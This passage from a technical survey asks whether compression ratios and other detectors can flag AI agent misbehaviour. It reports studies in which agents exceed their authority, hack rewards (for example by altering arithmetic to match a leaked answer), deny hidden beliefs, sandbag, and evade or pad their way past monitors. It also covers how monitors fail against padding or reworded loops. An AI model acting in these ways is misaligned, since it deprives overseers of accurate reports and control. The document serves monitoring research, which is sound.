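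Of these measures, the one in *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a code length. The paper takes a fixed set of recorded runs and calculates the log probability a given agent assigns to each recorded action, which is the action's code length with the sign reversed. It then subtracts the agent's average, so that general confidence doesn't count, and uses the resulting list of values as the agent's position on a map. Two agents are close together if they assign relatively low probabilities to the same actions.

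This reverses the procedure described earlier by scoring old runs with the current agent, rather than new runs with a model of old behaviour. Someone could therefore compare an agent before and after an update without running it on any tasks again.

Fujikawa and colleagues ran eight models and compared the map's distances with the measured differences in behaviour for all 28 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.95, but the map overestimated the differences by a median factor of 7.5. It can therefore show which of two updates changed an agent more, but not by how much. In a larger test with 100 models, those close together on the map also took similar sequences of actions when run.

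The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to a specified text, which many commercial services don't provide. It also describes an agent in general, so it can't flag one bad run. An agent's position doesn't change if its weights and scaffold stay the same, even if what it has stored in memory changes its behaviour.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, point out that a monitor based on reference runs can miss drift in situations the record doesn't cover. Their alternative needs no record of healthy behaviour and measures how much each message reduces uncertainty about the reply, beyond what the previous message already revealed. This number should fall if an agent's replies stop depending on what it is told. Replacing messages with others from the same conversation lowered it by 87% to 92%, so it responds to a broken link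 between message and reply. But it was measurable on the model's side in only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a model, and Hafez and colleagues have not tested it on labelled cases of drift.

### Unauthorised actions that look normal

A reference record shows what an agent usually does, which may differ from what its user has allowed. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that exceed their authority without any attacker telling them to. They built 648 tasks that an agent can complete with permitted tools and data, and added a tempting shortcut or extra source of information to each. They counted a run as drifting if any tool call matched a violation on a list prepared for that task. Drift in this sense can happen within a single run, unlike drift that means a change over months.

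The 13 models tested crossed a boundary in 3% to 61% of runs, depending on the model. The tasks were designed to tempt the agent, so these rates don't estimate how often violations happen in ordinary use. More capable models generally crossed boundaries more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of tasks and crossed a boundary in 57% of runs. Its success rate works out to about 92% in runs with a violation and 93% in runs without, so a monitor that looks for signs of failure would be almost useless for detecting these violations.

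Cao and colleagues also examined the first violation in each of 600 drifting runs, 200 from each of three models. Three language models judged whether the violation advanced the task and whether there was evidence of an error. By majority vote, 85.4% of the violations advanced the task with no evidence of an error, and another 12.0% advanced it with such evidence.

The exact split is uncertain. The judges agreed 92.4% of the time on whether an action related to the task, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.045. Both figures can be true because the judges gave nearly every action the same label, so they would have agreed most of the time by chance. Their kappa on the reasons for the violations was also low, at 0.085, and no person checked the labels. The general finding that most of these violations looked like attempts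 to do the task well is more believable than the exact figure of 85.4%.

A compressor could miss such violations, as two runs of the same task show. A user asks for a summary of a financial report for the marketing team. One agent reads the report and emails a summary. Another reads the report, then reads the confidential minutes of a board meeting, adds next quarter's budget plans to the summary and emails it. In a log with one letter per action, the only difference is an extra R for "read". In the four-action example above, a read takes 1 bit, fewer than any other action.

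Collecting too much data was the most common violation for every model, so the extra action will often be a read or a search. One more search than usual is hardly suspicious. Even in a full text log, a forbidden file's name takes up about as much space as that of any other new file, and normal runs often mention new files.

The three models that drifted most also repeated their violations. Tasks that led to a violation at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of attempts. A reference record from the same agent would therefore probably contain the same violations, and the compressor would treat them as normal. To prevent this, people have to check that the actions in the reference runs were authorised, as well as checking the results. Clean examples do exist, since for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one of eight models completed the task without a violation.

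A more detailed log would help in some cases. *DriftGuard* (2026), which studies how an agent's stored memories alter its behaviour, separately records changes in which tool is called, in its arguments, and in the order or purpose of the calls. A log of tool names alone would miss an agent that starts searching its manager's mailbox with the same tool it uses to search its own. The paper cautions that a changed action doesn't by itself show an effect on security or the task.

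When the limits are known, it is simpler to check each call against a list of permitted tools and data. The result doesn't depend on how often the agent has broken the rule before. But someone has to write the list, and they may leave something out. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their benchmark, which can't detect a violation that nobody thought to list. A reference score might catch some of those violations if they are rare and look different from ordinary work.

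### Detectors trained on agent runs

Another option is to train a model to recognise bad runs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, took successful runs from 13 kinds of task and damaged one step in each run. They inserted a reasoning or tool error, added a useless detour or loop, or made the agent carry on when it should have stopped. A language model then wrote the rest of the run. This produced 31,742 damaged runs, which they paired with the originals. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on most of this data to decide whether a run was abnormal and to find the first bad step.

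The trained detector, TrajAD, had an F1 score of 81.8% on runs it had not seen, compared with 70.4% for the same model without training. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad runs caught. The improvement in finding the bad step was much larger, from 5.5% to 53.8%. A compressor's score for the whole run can't locate the bad step, although a sliding window can narrow down where a loop begins.

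Some of that skill carried over to a new setting. A version trained without "embodied" tasks, in which an agent acts in a simulated physical world, reached an F1 of 83.1% on them, close to the 83.8% of the version trained with them. But it was worse at finding the bad step, at 38.3% compared with 52.5%.

Artificial damage may be easier to recognise than natural mistakes, because the detector can learn patterns typical of the model that wrote the damaged runs. *OpenClawBench* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling anomalies that occur naturally when six open-weight models carry out tasks. A detector that does well on both kinds of data would be more convincing.

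*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the reference method because it learns from normal runs. It identifies which tools usually come before which, splits the runs into short recurring sequences, and uses a language model to summarise the conditions under which each sequence occurs. For example, one rule might be that knee or arm pain leads to a referral to orthopaedics. A new run must pass a check on the order of its tool calls and then a check on these conditions.

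The second check covers cases that a compressor would miss if given only a log of tool names. If a medical agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic, the order of calls may still be familiar. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 148 of 150 medical runs that had a familiar order but the wrong content, compared with 113 for DeepSeek-V3 alone.

Across five underlying models, TraceAegis's F1 scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 for the medical agent and from 0.74 to 0.94 for an agent that handles purchase requests. In a security exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers had tampered with the sequence of actions. Those 140 runs included no normal ones, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

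*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), an audit of such detectors, reports that about half the runs in the main tests were abnormal. Real deployments should have far fewer. The best medical result implies that the detector caught 96% of abnormal runs and raised about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs (3.3%). At those rates, if only 100 of 10,000 runs were abnormal, the detector would catch 96 and raise about 330 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in four would be correct.

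The audit also examines what happens when an agent gets new tools. One of its representations of a run counts the calls to each tool that appeared in training, so all runs that use only new tools look identical, with every count at zero. Compressors don't need a fixed list of tools, but a reference record has a similar limitation, because anything the agent does with a new tool will look unusual at first.

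Neither TrajAD nor TraceAegis has been compared with a compressor, so it isn't known how much of their performance a score that takes less compute could match. TrajAD's inserted loops would be a good first test. Excess permissions would be a harder test for TraceAegis, because if an agent's normal runs included habitual violations, TraceAegis would learn those violations as rules.

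## Detecting deceptive reasoning and reward hacking

When an agent oversteps its authority, its log contains the forbidden action, but a deceptive trace may contain nothing unusual because its purpose is what makes it deceptive. No published study appears to have tested whether compression ratios separate traces labelled honest from those labelled deceptive. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from other measures of text, research on human liars, and detectors that don't use a compressor.

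The closest measurement is in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), which joins the correct answers from a test set into one file and the incorrect ones into another, and compares their gzip ratios. When several rules had produced the incorrect answers, the gap between the ratios grew with the number of rules, because more rules made the text more varied. In those cases, the gap reflected the variety of the incorrect answers rather than the fact that they were wrong. A wrong answer also isn't deceptive unless the model is trying to mislead someone.

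### Would a lie be simpler or more detailed?

One argument is that deceptive text should compress better than honest text. A liar has to hold back the truth, invent something else and keep the story consistent, which leaves less attention to spare, so the liar may fall back on short sentences, common words and repetition. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) uses 26 language features based on four theories of human deception, and measures this mental effort with features such as the number of words and sentences, syllables per word and readability. Another of the four theories, reality monitoring, predicts that lies contain fewer perceptual details, such as sights and sounds, because liars are describing something they didn't experience. Fewer details would mean less new material, so the ratio should fall.

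The opposite argument is that deception would raise the ratio, because deception is strategic and adds new material. A liar who wants to be believed may add names, times and reasons that an honest speaker wouldn't bother with. A model might also write down the extra planning that Carlsmith expects of a schemer.

Deception may also make no visible difference to a trace's compressibility. An agent might lie by writing "All the tests passed" when two failed, and an honest report would be about as long and as varied.

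Experiments on people support the idea that lying takes mental effort. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which time pressure made people more honest, and brain research that links deception to more activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control. These studies don't show that lies use simpler language, which would require measuring what liars write. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a study of the limits of detecting deception from text, includes lexical diversity among its cues, which Thakur called vocabulary richness in studying coding agents. Research on human deception therefore already uses a measure related to the compression score, and both are sensitive to text length.

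Findings about how people lie may not carry over to language models. A standard model does about the same amount of computation for each token whether the statement is true or false, so there is no obvious reason why lying would leave it less capacity for vocabulary or grammar. Reality monitoring compares memories with inventions, but a model that describes a day at the beach has no memory of one, whether its account is meant to be honest or deceptive. People also tend to become less honest when they have time to think, while Yuan and colleagues found that models become more honest when they reason first. Finally, the research on people mostly concerns statements meant for someone else, but a chain of thought comes before the answer and may not be meant for any reader.

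### Surface marks in deceptive answers

Models' deceptive answers do sometimes differ from their honest ones in wording. For *RogueAI* (2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1, one prompted to tell the truth and the other to deceive, and then chose which one to shut off. Across 415 completed games, they picked the deceiver 56.6% of the time. The answers differed as follows:

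| Average per answer | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedging expressions, such as "perhaps" | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Always choosing the agent that wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time. A simple statistical model that also counted hedges, question marks and ellipses was right 75.6% of the time. Question marks were the strongest clue and word count the weakest.

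A compressor is badly suited to finding these differences. It treats a question mark like any other character, and it compresses the start of a text poorly, which has a large effect on the ratio at about 70 words. The deceptive agent's shorter answers might so have a slightly higher ratio even if they were no more varied. Someone who hadn't corrected for length could mistake this for evidence that lies are more detailed.

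*Beyond Belief* (2026) compares misinformation with neutral text that the same models wrote on the same topics. The misinformation contained an average of 0.90 to 1.68 vague phrases per paragraph, such as "many residents", "some experts" and "in recent months", depending on the model and topic, while the neutral text contained none. Its words were also shorter on average in nearly every comparison, by up to about one letter. Stock phrases might lower the compression ratio a little, but with only one or two per paragraph, the effect would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between texts. Searching for the phrases directly would work much better.

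In both studies, the researchers told the models to deceive or misinform. The differences may therefore reflect how a model follows that instruction, and a model that deceives without being told to could write differently. Both studies also examined finished answers, not the reasoning behind them.

### Predicting a decision to deceive from the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues did examine reasoning, using DoubleBind, a set of social dilemmas they wrote in which honesty leads to a loss that the researchers can increase. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. They also added such losses to dilemmas from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas. They tested open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, as well as Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

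Each model had to choose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning. Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning made them more likely to choose the honest option, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect, although the amount of reasoning made little difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers then tested whether another model could predict the decision from the reasoning that came before it. They took equal numbers of Gemma 3 27B traces that ended in honest and in deceptive recommendations. They cut each trace just before it revealed the decision, which left 996 words on average, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the outcome. It was right for about 97% of the honest traces and about 53% of the deceptive ones.

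Gemini's predictions were more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the 53% as no better than chance. A coin toss would also label half of the honest traces as deceptive, whereas Gemini did so for only about 3%. Given 100 traces of each kind, it would flag about 53 deceptive traces and 3 honest ones, so roughly 95% of its flags would be correct. The text revealed about half of the decisions to deceive, while the rest looked like decisions to be honest.

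One of the missed cases might resemble an example in the paper. A babysitter has given a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians, and the parents ask who ate it. The babysitter can either admit that the child ate it or claim to have eaten it instead. Gemma lists the pros and cons of each option at length, noting that the second is "a direct lie" and could end badly if the parents find out. It then recommends the lie, to spare the child punishment and protect the babysitter's income.

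Gemma's traces usually follow this pattern of benefits and drawbacks whichever option it chooses. A compressor would find the same repeated headings in both kinds of trace.

The Qwen and Olmo traces were less regular, so the researchers couldn't cut them cleanly before the decision. They kept the first 1,000 words instead, and did the same for Gemma to allow a comparison:

| Model | Honest decisions predicted | Deceptive decisions predicted |
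|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 70% |
| Qwen3 30B | 99% | 81% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 93% | 73% |

Many of these shortened traces contain the decision itself, so the figures overstate how well the reasoning predicts it. Even so, the predictions missed 19% to 30% of the deceptive decisions.

The paper also compares the lengths of "honest segments" and "deceptive segments". The researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it choose immediately. An honest segment is a series of consecutive sentences after each of which the model chose honesty. In cases where reasoning had changed the model's choice, honest segments were longer than deceptive ones, and traces that ended in deception switched between honesty and deception more often. This shows that the model's leaning towards deception was less stable than its leaning towards honesty. It doesn't show whether deceptive passages had shorter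 sentences, fewer details or more repetition, so it can't be used to predict the compression ratio.

In another of the paper's comparisons, Gemini 3 Flash read pairs of traces and judged which kept to one line of argument throughout, without major reversals. It chose the honest trace 68% of the time on average. The order of presentation affected its judgements. In one of the four settings, it chose the honest trace 75.5% of the time when that trace came first and 59% when it came second. A trace with more reversals might compress better because it returns to earlier points, or worse because it brings in new ones.

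These results come from models whose final answers openly recommended lying to someone else. A model deceiving its own user, or the people monitoring it, has more reason to keep the decision to deceive out of its reasoning.

### Reward hacking that repeats itself

Reward hacking can make a trace very easy to compress. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with several reward models, which score each step of its reasoning. This method needs no answer key, but the model can learn to write steps that score well without solving the problem. With two existing kinds of reward model, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the outputs became long and extremely repetitive. In one example, the model starts a sensible solution about an arithmetic sequence, then repeats "Let's solve the first 9 terms:" and finally produces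 garbled strings such as "Let9".

The researchers measured this with a repeat score based on short strings of words:

> repetition = 1 − (number of distinct strings ÷ total number of strings)

Zhang and colleagues calculated repetition for strings of two words and of three, and kept the larger value as the score. For example, the text "check the parser check the parser check the parser" contains eight word pairs, of which three are distinct, so its repetition for pairs is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625. For strings of three words it is 0.571, so the score is 0.625. In the two failed training runs, the score came close to its maximum of 1. They did not run a compressor, but zlib would easily detect exact repetition on that scale.

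They also designed a reward model that avoided the problem in their tests. It estimates the probability that each step is wrong, given that all earlier steps were sound. This ties the step rewards to the chance of reaching a correct answer. The model trained with it scored 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% for the two models that had learned to repeat themselves.

But reward hacking did not always produce repetition. Three of the researchers' variant reward formulas led to hacking in which the responses became very short. A flag for low compression ratios would catch the repetitive runs but probably miss these. Tracking average response length during training would have shown a change in both cases.

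### Reward hacking behind ordinary reasoning

A model can also exploit a loophole while writing what looks like a normal solution. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) call this implicit reward hacking in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. They trained Qwen models of different sizes on maths and coding problems with deliberate loopholes. In one maths setting, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the program that checked the answers accepted any negative number.

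In an example of the first loophole, the model has to count the ways of arranging seven books on a shelf, and the leaked answer is 48. The model writes that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is actually 96, so the model has changed the result to match the answer it had already seen. An equation that ends in 48 compresses about as well as one that ends in 96. In an example of the second loophole, the model calculates 115,200 and puts a minus sign in front of its final answer, which adds a single character to the text.

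Wang and colleagues' detection method, TRACE, relies on the fact that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. It checks how early in its reasoning the model can already earn the reward:

1. Cut the model's chain of thought at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
2. At each cut, make the model answer immediately. For maths, sample five answers and record the share that earn the reward. For code, record the share of tests that the program passes, or full marks if it exploits a loophole in the checker.
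3. Plot this reward against the percentage of the reasoning that the model was allowed to use, and calculate the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if the area is larger than the average for the same model before training, when it presumably wasn't hacking.

Here is an invented example with two responses to the same maths problem:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
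| Reward with the leaked answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward without it | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.975 for the first response and 0.275 for the second. The first model hardly needed its reasoning, while the second could answer reliably only at the end.

The researchers labelled the responses by testing the model without the loophole. For example, if the model failed when they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one, they counted its original response as hacking. They then compared TRACE with language models that monitored the full chain of thought for signs of exploitation. The monitor had 72 billion parameters for maths and 32 billion for code.

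In one test, TRACE and the monitor had to separate hacked responses from normal ones by a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use leaked answers. On maths, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The monitor did badly on code because the model wrote a plausible justification for a solution it had copied. TRACE still scored above 0.8 on maths when only part of the training data contained a loophole, which is a more realistic situation.

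The text monitors did better when exploiting the loophole took some work. In a separate experiment, the researchers disguised the leaked answer as a short calculation, such as writing 12 as 3 × 3 + 3. The model then had to do the calculation in its chain of thought, where the monitor could see it. Text is most useful for monitoring when the model needs to write something down to misbehave.

TRACE measures how much the model depended on its reasoning, not how repetitive that reasoning is. Suppose a model writes the same trace for a problem with and without a leaked answer. The compression ratios would be identical, but the TRACE scores could differ widely, because only with the leaked answer could the model have answered at the start. A running total of 32 numbers compresses well but should get a low TRACE score, since a model can't give the final sum after the first few lines.

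The two scores might still be related. A model that has the answer early may fill the rest of its trace with padding, which can be repetitive. But during training, reasoning length changed similarly for hacking and non-hacking models, so the hacking models weren't just writing more. No one has tested whether their reasoning was more compressible.

TRACE has its own limits. The user has to be able to interrupt the model's reasoning, force an answer and calculate the reward, which rules out many commercial models and most open-ended tasks. A model that habitually rechecks easy problems will get a high score without cheating, and so may one that can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. Wang and colleagues expect that training a model to lower its TRACE score would teach it to write a full-length chain of thought before exploiting a loophole. One of their smaller models exploited a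 code loophole without writing any reasoning, so TRACE and the monitor had nothing to analyse.

### When the evidence isn't in the text

Frontier models may be getting better at keeping incriminating information out of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning its chain of thought is a poorer guide to misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

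These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than how often it hides its reasoning in normal use. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and saw no evidence of hidden messages within ordinary-looking reasoning. But OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

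A better compressor would not solve this problem, because any score calculated from a trace can use only the information in it. If a model writes the same kinds of text whether or not it has something to hide, honest and deceptive traces will have the same distribution of compression ratios, and the AUROC will be 0.5. The same limit applies to a language model that reads only the trace. Astra's traces are unusually hard to compress, but that does not make a high ratio a sign of concealment, since terse writing has the same effect.

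A monitor can overcome the limit by using evidence other than the trace. For instance, comparing an agent's report with its action log might reveal a false claim about a test. TRACE gets more information by making the model answer again, and other detectors use the model's internal activations.

### The detectors a compressor would have to beat

The fairest comparison so far of methods for catching lies is by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. They tested four detectors:

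- A language model that reads the chain of thought and judges whether the answer is a lie.
- A classifier that asks the suspect model unrelated yes-or-no questions afterwards and looks at the probabilities of its replies.
- An existing "probe", a simple classifier that reads the model's activations.
- A new probe, Did-You-Lie, trained on activations from conversations that include a follow-up question about lying.

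They first tested the detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell, using trivia questions that each model could answer correctly. The test covered 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones.

They then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version treats the user as a woman. When translating "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows she is female but should deny this, and then answers that it has no information about her gender.

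The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies from the original Qwen models, the three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the two older methods fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and Did-You-Lie fell to 0.65. The language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82.

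The researchers acknowledge that the last figure makes detection look easier than it is. They used the chain of thought to confirm that the trained models really held the beliefs they were denying, so the test includes only liars whose reasoning reveals the truth, which are the easiest for a reader to catch. A compressor would benefit much less from such revealing reasoning, because "I should deny knowing the user's gender" is a short, ordinary sentence that could add about as many bytes as a sentence on any other new subject.

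The need for proof also affects how far to trust earlier results. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or just repeat it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A compressor tested on their traces might detect only the effects of unusual training.

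Other figures for activation-based detectors need to be interpreted with similar caution. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and on simple role-play, then tested them in more realistic settings. In their main result, a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found an error in the released code that sets the alarm threshold, and got a detection rate of 73.2% after correcting it. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) report 89% accuracy from activations in reasoning models, but on deception they had deliberately induced.

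Users of commercial models rarely have access to activations, so their practical alternative to a compressor is a language model that reads the trace. This method achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82 when the trace stated the hidden belief, but an F1 below 0.1 when a coding model justified a copied solution. A compressor would be most valuable in cases like the copied solution, but there is no evidence that it would do better.

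## Testing a compressibility flag before relying on it

A compression flag may work on one agent and fail on another, so users should first test it on labelled runs of the agent they want to monitor. They should mainly check whether the compressor adds anything to simpler measures, such as trace length. They must make most of their choices before seeing the results, because a useless flag can look good by luck when there are enough thresholds and window sizes to choose from.

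### Naming the target and labelling the runs

The first step is to pick one target behaviour and define it precisely enough that two people would label the same runs the same way. For loops, the definition could be "the agent made the same tool call at least five times, with the same arguments and the same result". "Bad reasoning" is too vague. The tester should also predict whether the behaviour will make the compression ratio rise or fall.

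The second step is to collect runs and label them without using the compressor. *LoopGuard* labels a run as a loop only if its compression ratio is low, so a compressor tested against those labels would look accurate whatever it detected.

The normal runs should include some that look suspicious, such as an agent that checks a server repeatedly while it waits for a job. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that 11.7% of one detector's alerts were right when attacks made up 2% of runs and all the other runs were plainly harmless. The figure fell to 7.6% when 27% of the harmless runs were "hard negatives", which are easy to mistake for attacks, and to 3.9% when all of them were.

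The number of bad runs usually limits how much a test can show. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which studies whether a model's confidence reveals its deception, reports an AUROC only if each group has at least ten responses, and includes both group sizes and a 95% interval. One score had an AUROC of 0.60 on 27 responses labelled deceptive and 106 others, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.70, so it may have been no better than guessing. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.08 with 50 bad runs and 500 normal ones, and about 0.04 with 200 and 2,000.

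Even 50 cases are hard to find when the behaviour is rare. If one run in a thousand is deceptive, finding 50 means labelling about 50,000 ordinary runs. The practical alternative is to add known bad cases and then weight the results to match the real rate. Discarding bad cases until they are rare enough is worse because it loses information. An earlier version of the audit of hijacked-agent detectors did this, and the interval for one detector was about 2.5 times as wide as with weighting.

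### Splitting the runs and fitting a baseline

The third step is to divide the runs into one part for fitting the detector, one for choosing its threshold and one for a single final test. All runs of the same task should go in the same part. Otherwise the detector can learn which tasks usually go wrong and appear to recognise bad runs. At least one model should appear only in the final test, to show whether the result carries over to new models.

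Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, followed much of this procedure for a small neural network designed to detect faulty agent runs. He set aside 5,822 test runs before training and chose the threshold on separate runs. However, two of the test collections contained only faulty runs. The detector caught 86% and 92% of these, but one that flagged every run would have caught 100%, so these results don't measure how often it flags normal runs by mistake.

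The fourth step is to build a baseline from measurements that don't need a compressor: the logarithm of the trace's length, the share of n-grams that repeat, and whether the run hit its token limit. Logistic regression, which combines several measurements into one probability, is enough for this. The fifth step is to add the length-corrected compression ratio, fit the regression again, and compare the two versions on the final test runs. The comparison should pair runs of the same task by the same model. Here is an invented result for loops:

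| Measurements used | AUROC | Loops caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio alone | 0.92 | 78% |
| Length, token limit and n-gram repetition | 0.93 | 81% |
| All of these together | 0.94 | 86% |

The compressor looks excellent on its own, but it adds only 0.01 to the baseline's AUROC. That gain may still be worth having, because the combined detector catches five more loops in every hundred than the baseline at the same false-alarm rate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so test results should include both AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

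The gain also needs an interval of its own, which comes from resampling whole tasks and scoring both detectors on each sample.

### Results that should end the project

The team should write down a stopping rule before the final test. Suppose it requires the compressor to catch at least three more loops in every hundred. If the interval for the gain runs from −1 to 2, the compressor isn't useful enough and the project should end. If the interval runs from −4 to 12, the test was too small to settle the question.

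The project should also end if the gain disappears when runs are compared within the same task, because the compressor was probably detecting difficulty. For deception, it should also end if deceptive traces have lower ratios in one model and higher ratios in another, because a flag can't rely on a signal that changes direction without warning. Failing the test matters less for loops, since the n-gram rule would still be available.

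Another useful check is to compare the flagged runs with the same number of runs chosen at random. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* did this for its rule-based monitor, which sent the agent an instruction to give no answer on 186 tasks. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 100 of those tasks wrongly. But it was wrong on 70% of tasks overall, so a random choice of 186 would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall comes from variation between runs, as two runs with the same setup disagreed on about 15% of the labels. Even so, the paper concludes the result doesn't support the claim that the monitor picks out wrong answers.

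### False alarms when bad runs are rare

A flag that passes these tests can still be useless if the behaviour is rare. Here are two invented examples, each with 100,000 runs:

| | Loops | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that are bad | 5% | 0.1% |
| Bad runs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| Bad runs flagged | 4,500 | 60 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| Normal runs flagged | 950 | 4,995 |
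| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 1.2% |

The loop flag goes off roughly 5,500 times and the deception flag roughly 5,100. Five out of six loop flags would point to a real loop. Reviewing the deception flags at ten minutes each would take about 840 hours and find 60 deceptive runs, but it would miss another 40 that were never flagged.

The calculation is simplest in odds:

> odds that a flag is right = (bad runs ÷ normal runs) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

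For loops, the odds that a flag is correct are 5/95 × 90, or about 4.7 to 1. For deception, they are 0.1/99.9 × 12, or about 1 to 83. For half the deception flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.06% without lowering the detection rate.

The invented rate of 0.1% is realistic for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each continued 54,218 past internal coding tasks with simulated tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's continuations and 0.135% of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. These flags are not confirmed cases, and they cover more than deception, including deleting data without permission and getting around security controls.

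Real detectors have the same problem. In the audit of hijacked-agent detectors, one had an AUROC of 0.879 but raised 12 false alerts for every correct one when 2% of runs contained attacks. If only 0.1% of runs contained attacks, just 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check academic citations and found that if 2% of citations were bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. By the formula above, GPT-5.1 flagged bad citations at only about twice the rate of good ones.

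*HALLMARK* also points out that the ranking of detectors doesn't depend on how common the problem is. A balanced test set can therefore show which of two detectors is better, but not whether either is worth using.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions before an agent takes them. Its minimum standard is that a monitor catches at least 75% of bad cases and that at least 70% of its flags are right when 8% of cases are bad. A monitor that only just met this standard would falsely flag 2.8% of normal runs. If only 0.1% of cases were bad, it would have to falsely flag no more than about 0.03% of normal runs, or one in 3,100, to keep 70% of its flags right.

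### Padding

Irrelevant text can move the score for a whole trace in either direction, because the score averages over everything in the trace. Such text may be added deliberately, but long tool outputs, quoted instructions and reminders from the scaffold can have the same effect. A normal score for the whole trace should therefore never count as proof that a run is sound.

Scoring the trace in windows helps because text in one window can't cancel out a problem in another, but the threshold still has to allow for the number of windows. Advani's first detectors used a different kind of score but also obscured local problems, because they averaged the numerical representations of all the steps in a run, which diluted the faulty ones. None had an F1 above 0.69. Trajectory Guard, which reads the steps in order, reached 0.92, though it did worse on long runs, with an F1 of 0.96 for runs of two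 to five steps and 0.87 for runs of eleven or more.

Another remedy is to compress each window with the prompt and the earlier part of the trace as context, so that text repeating them counts for little. Context also helped Advani, whose F1 rose to about 0.82 when he trained a detector to check whether a run suited its task. But a compressor can't measure relevance, so new material unrelated to the task still counts as new.

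The third remedy is to report each trace's length next to its ratio. Suppose an agent's traces for one kind of task are usually about 60 KB, and one trace is 400 KB with a normal ratio. Someone who saw only the ratio would have no reason to check that run. Its unusual length justifies a check but doesn't show that anything went wrong, because the task may just have been hard.

Unusually short traces also deserve attention. OpenAI found that telling Astra about a monitor on its chain of thought could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it evade the monitor.

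### Training a model against the score

If developers reward a model for keeping its compression ratio in the normal range, the model can learn to change its wording but not its behaviour. A stuck agent might reword each attempt, which would bring the ratio closer to normal and remove the monitor's best signal.

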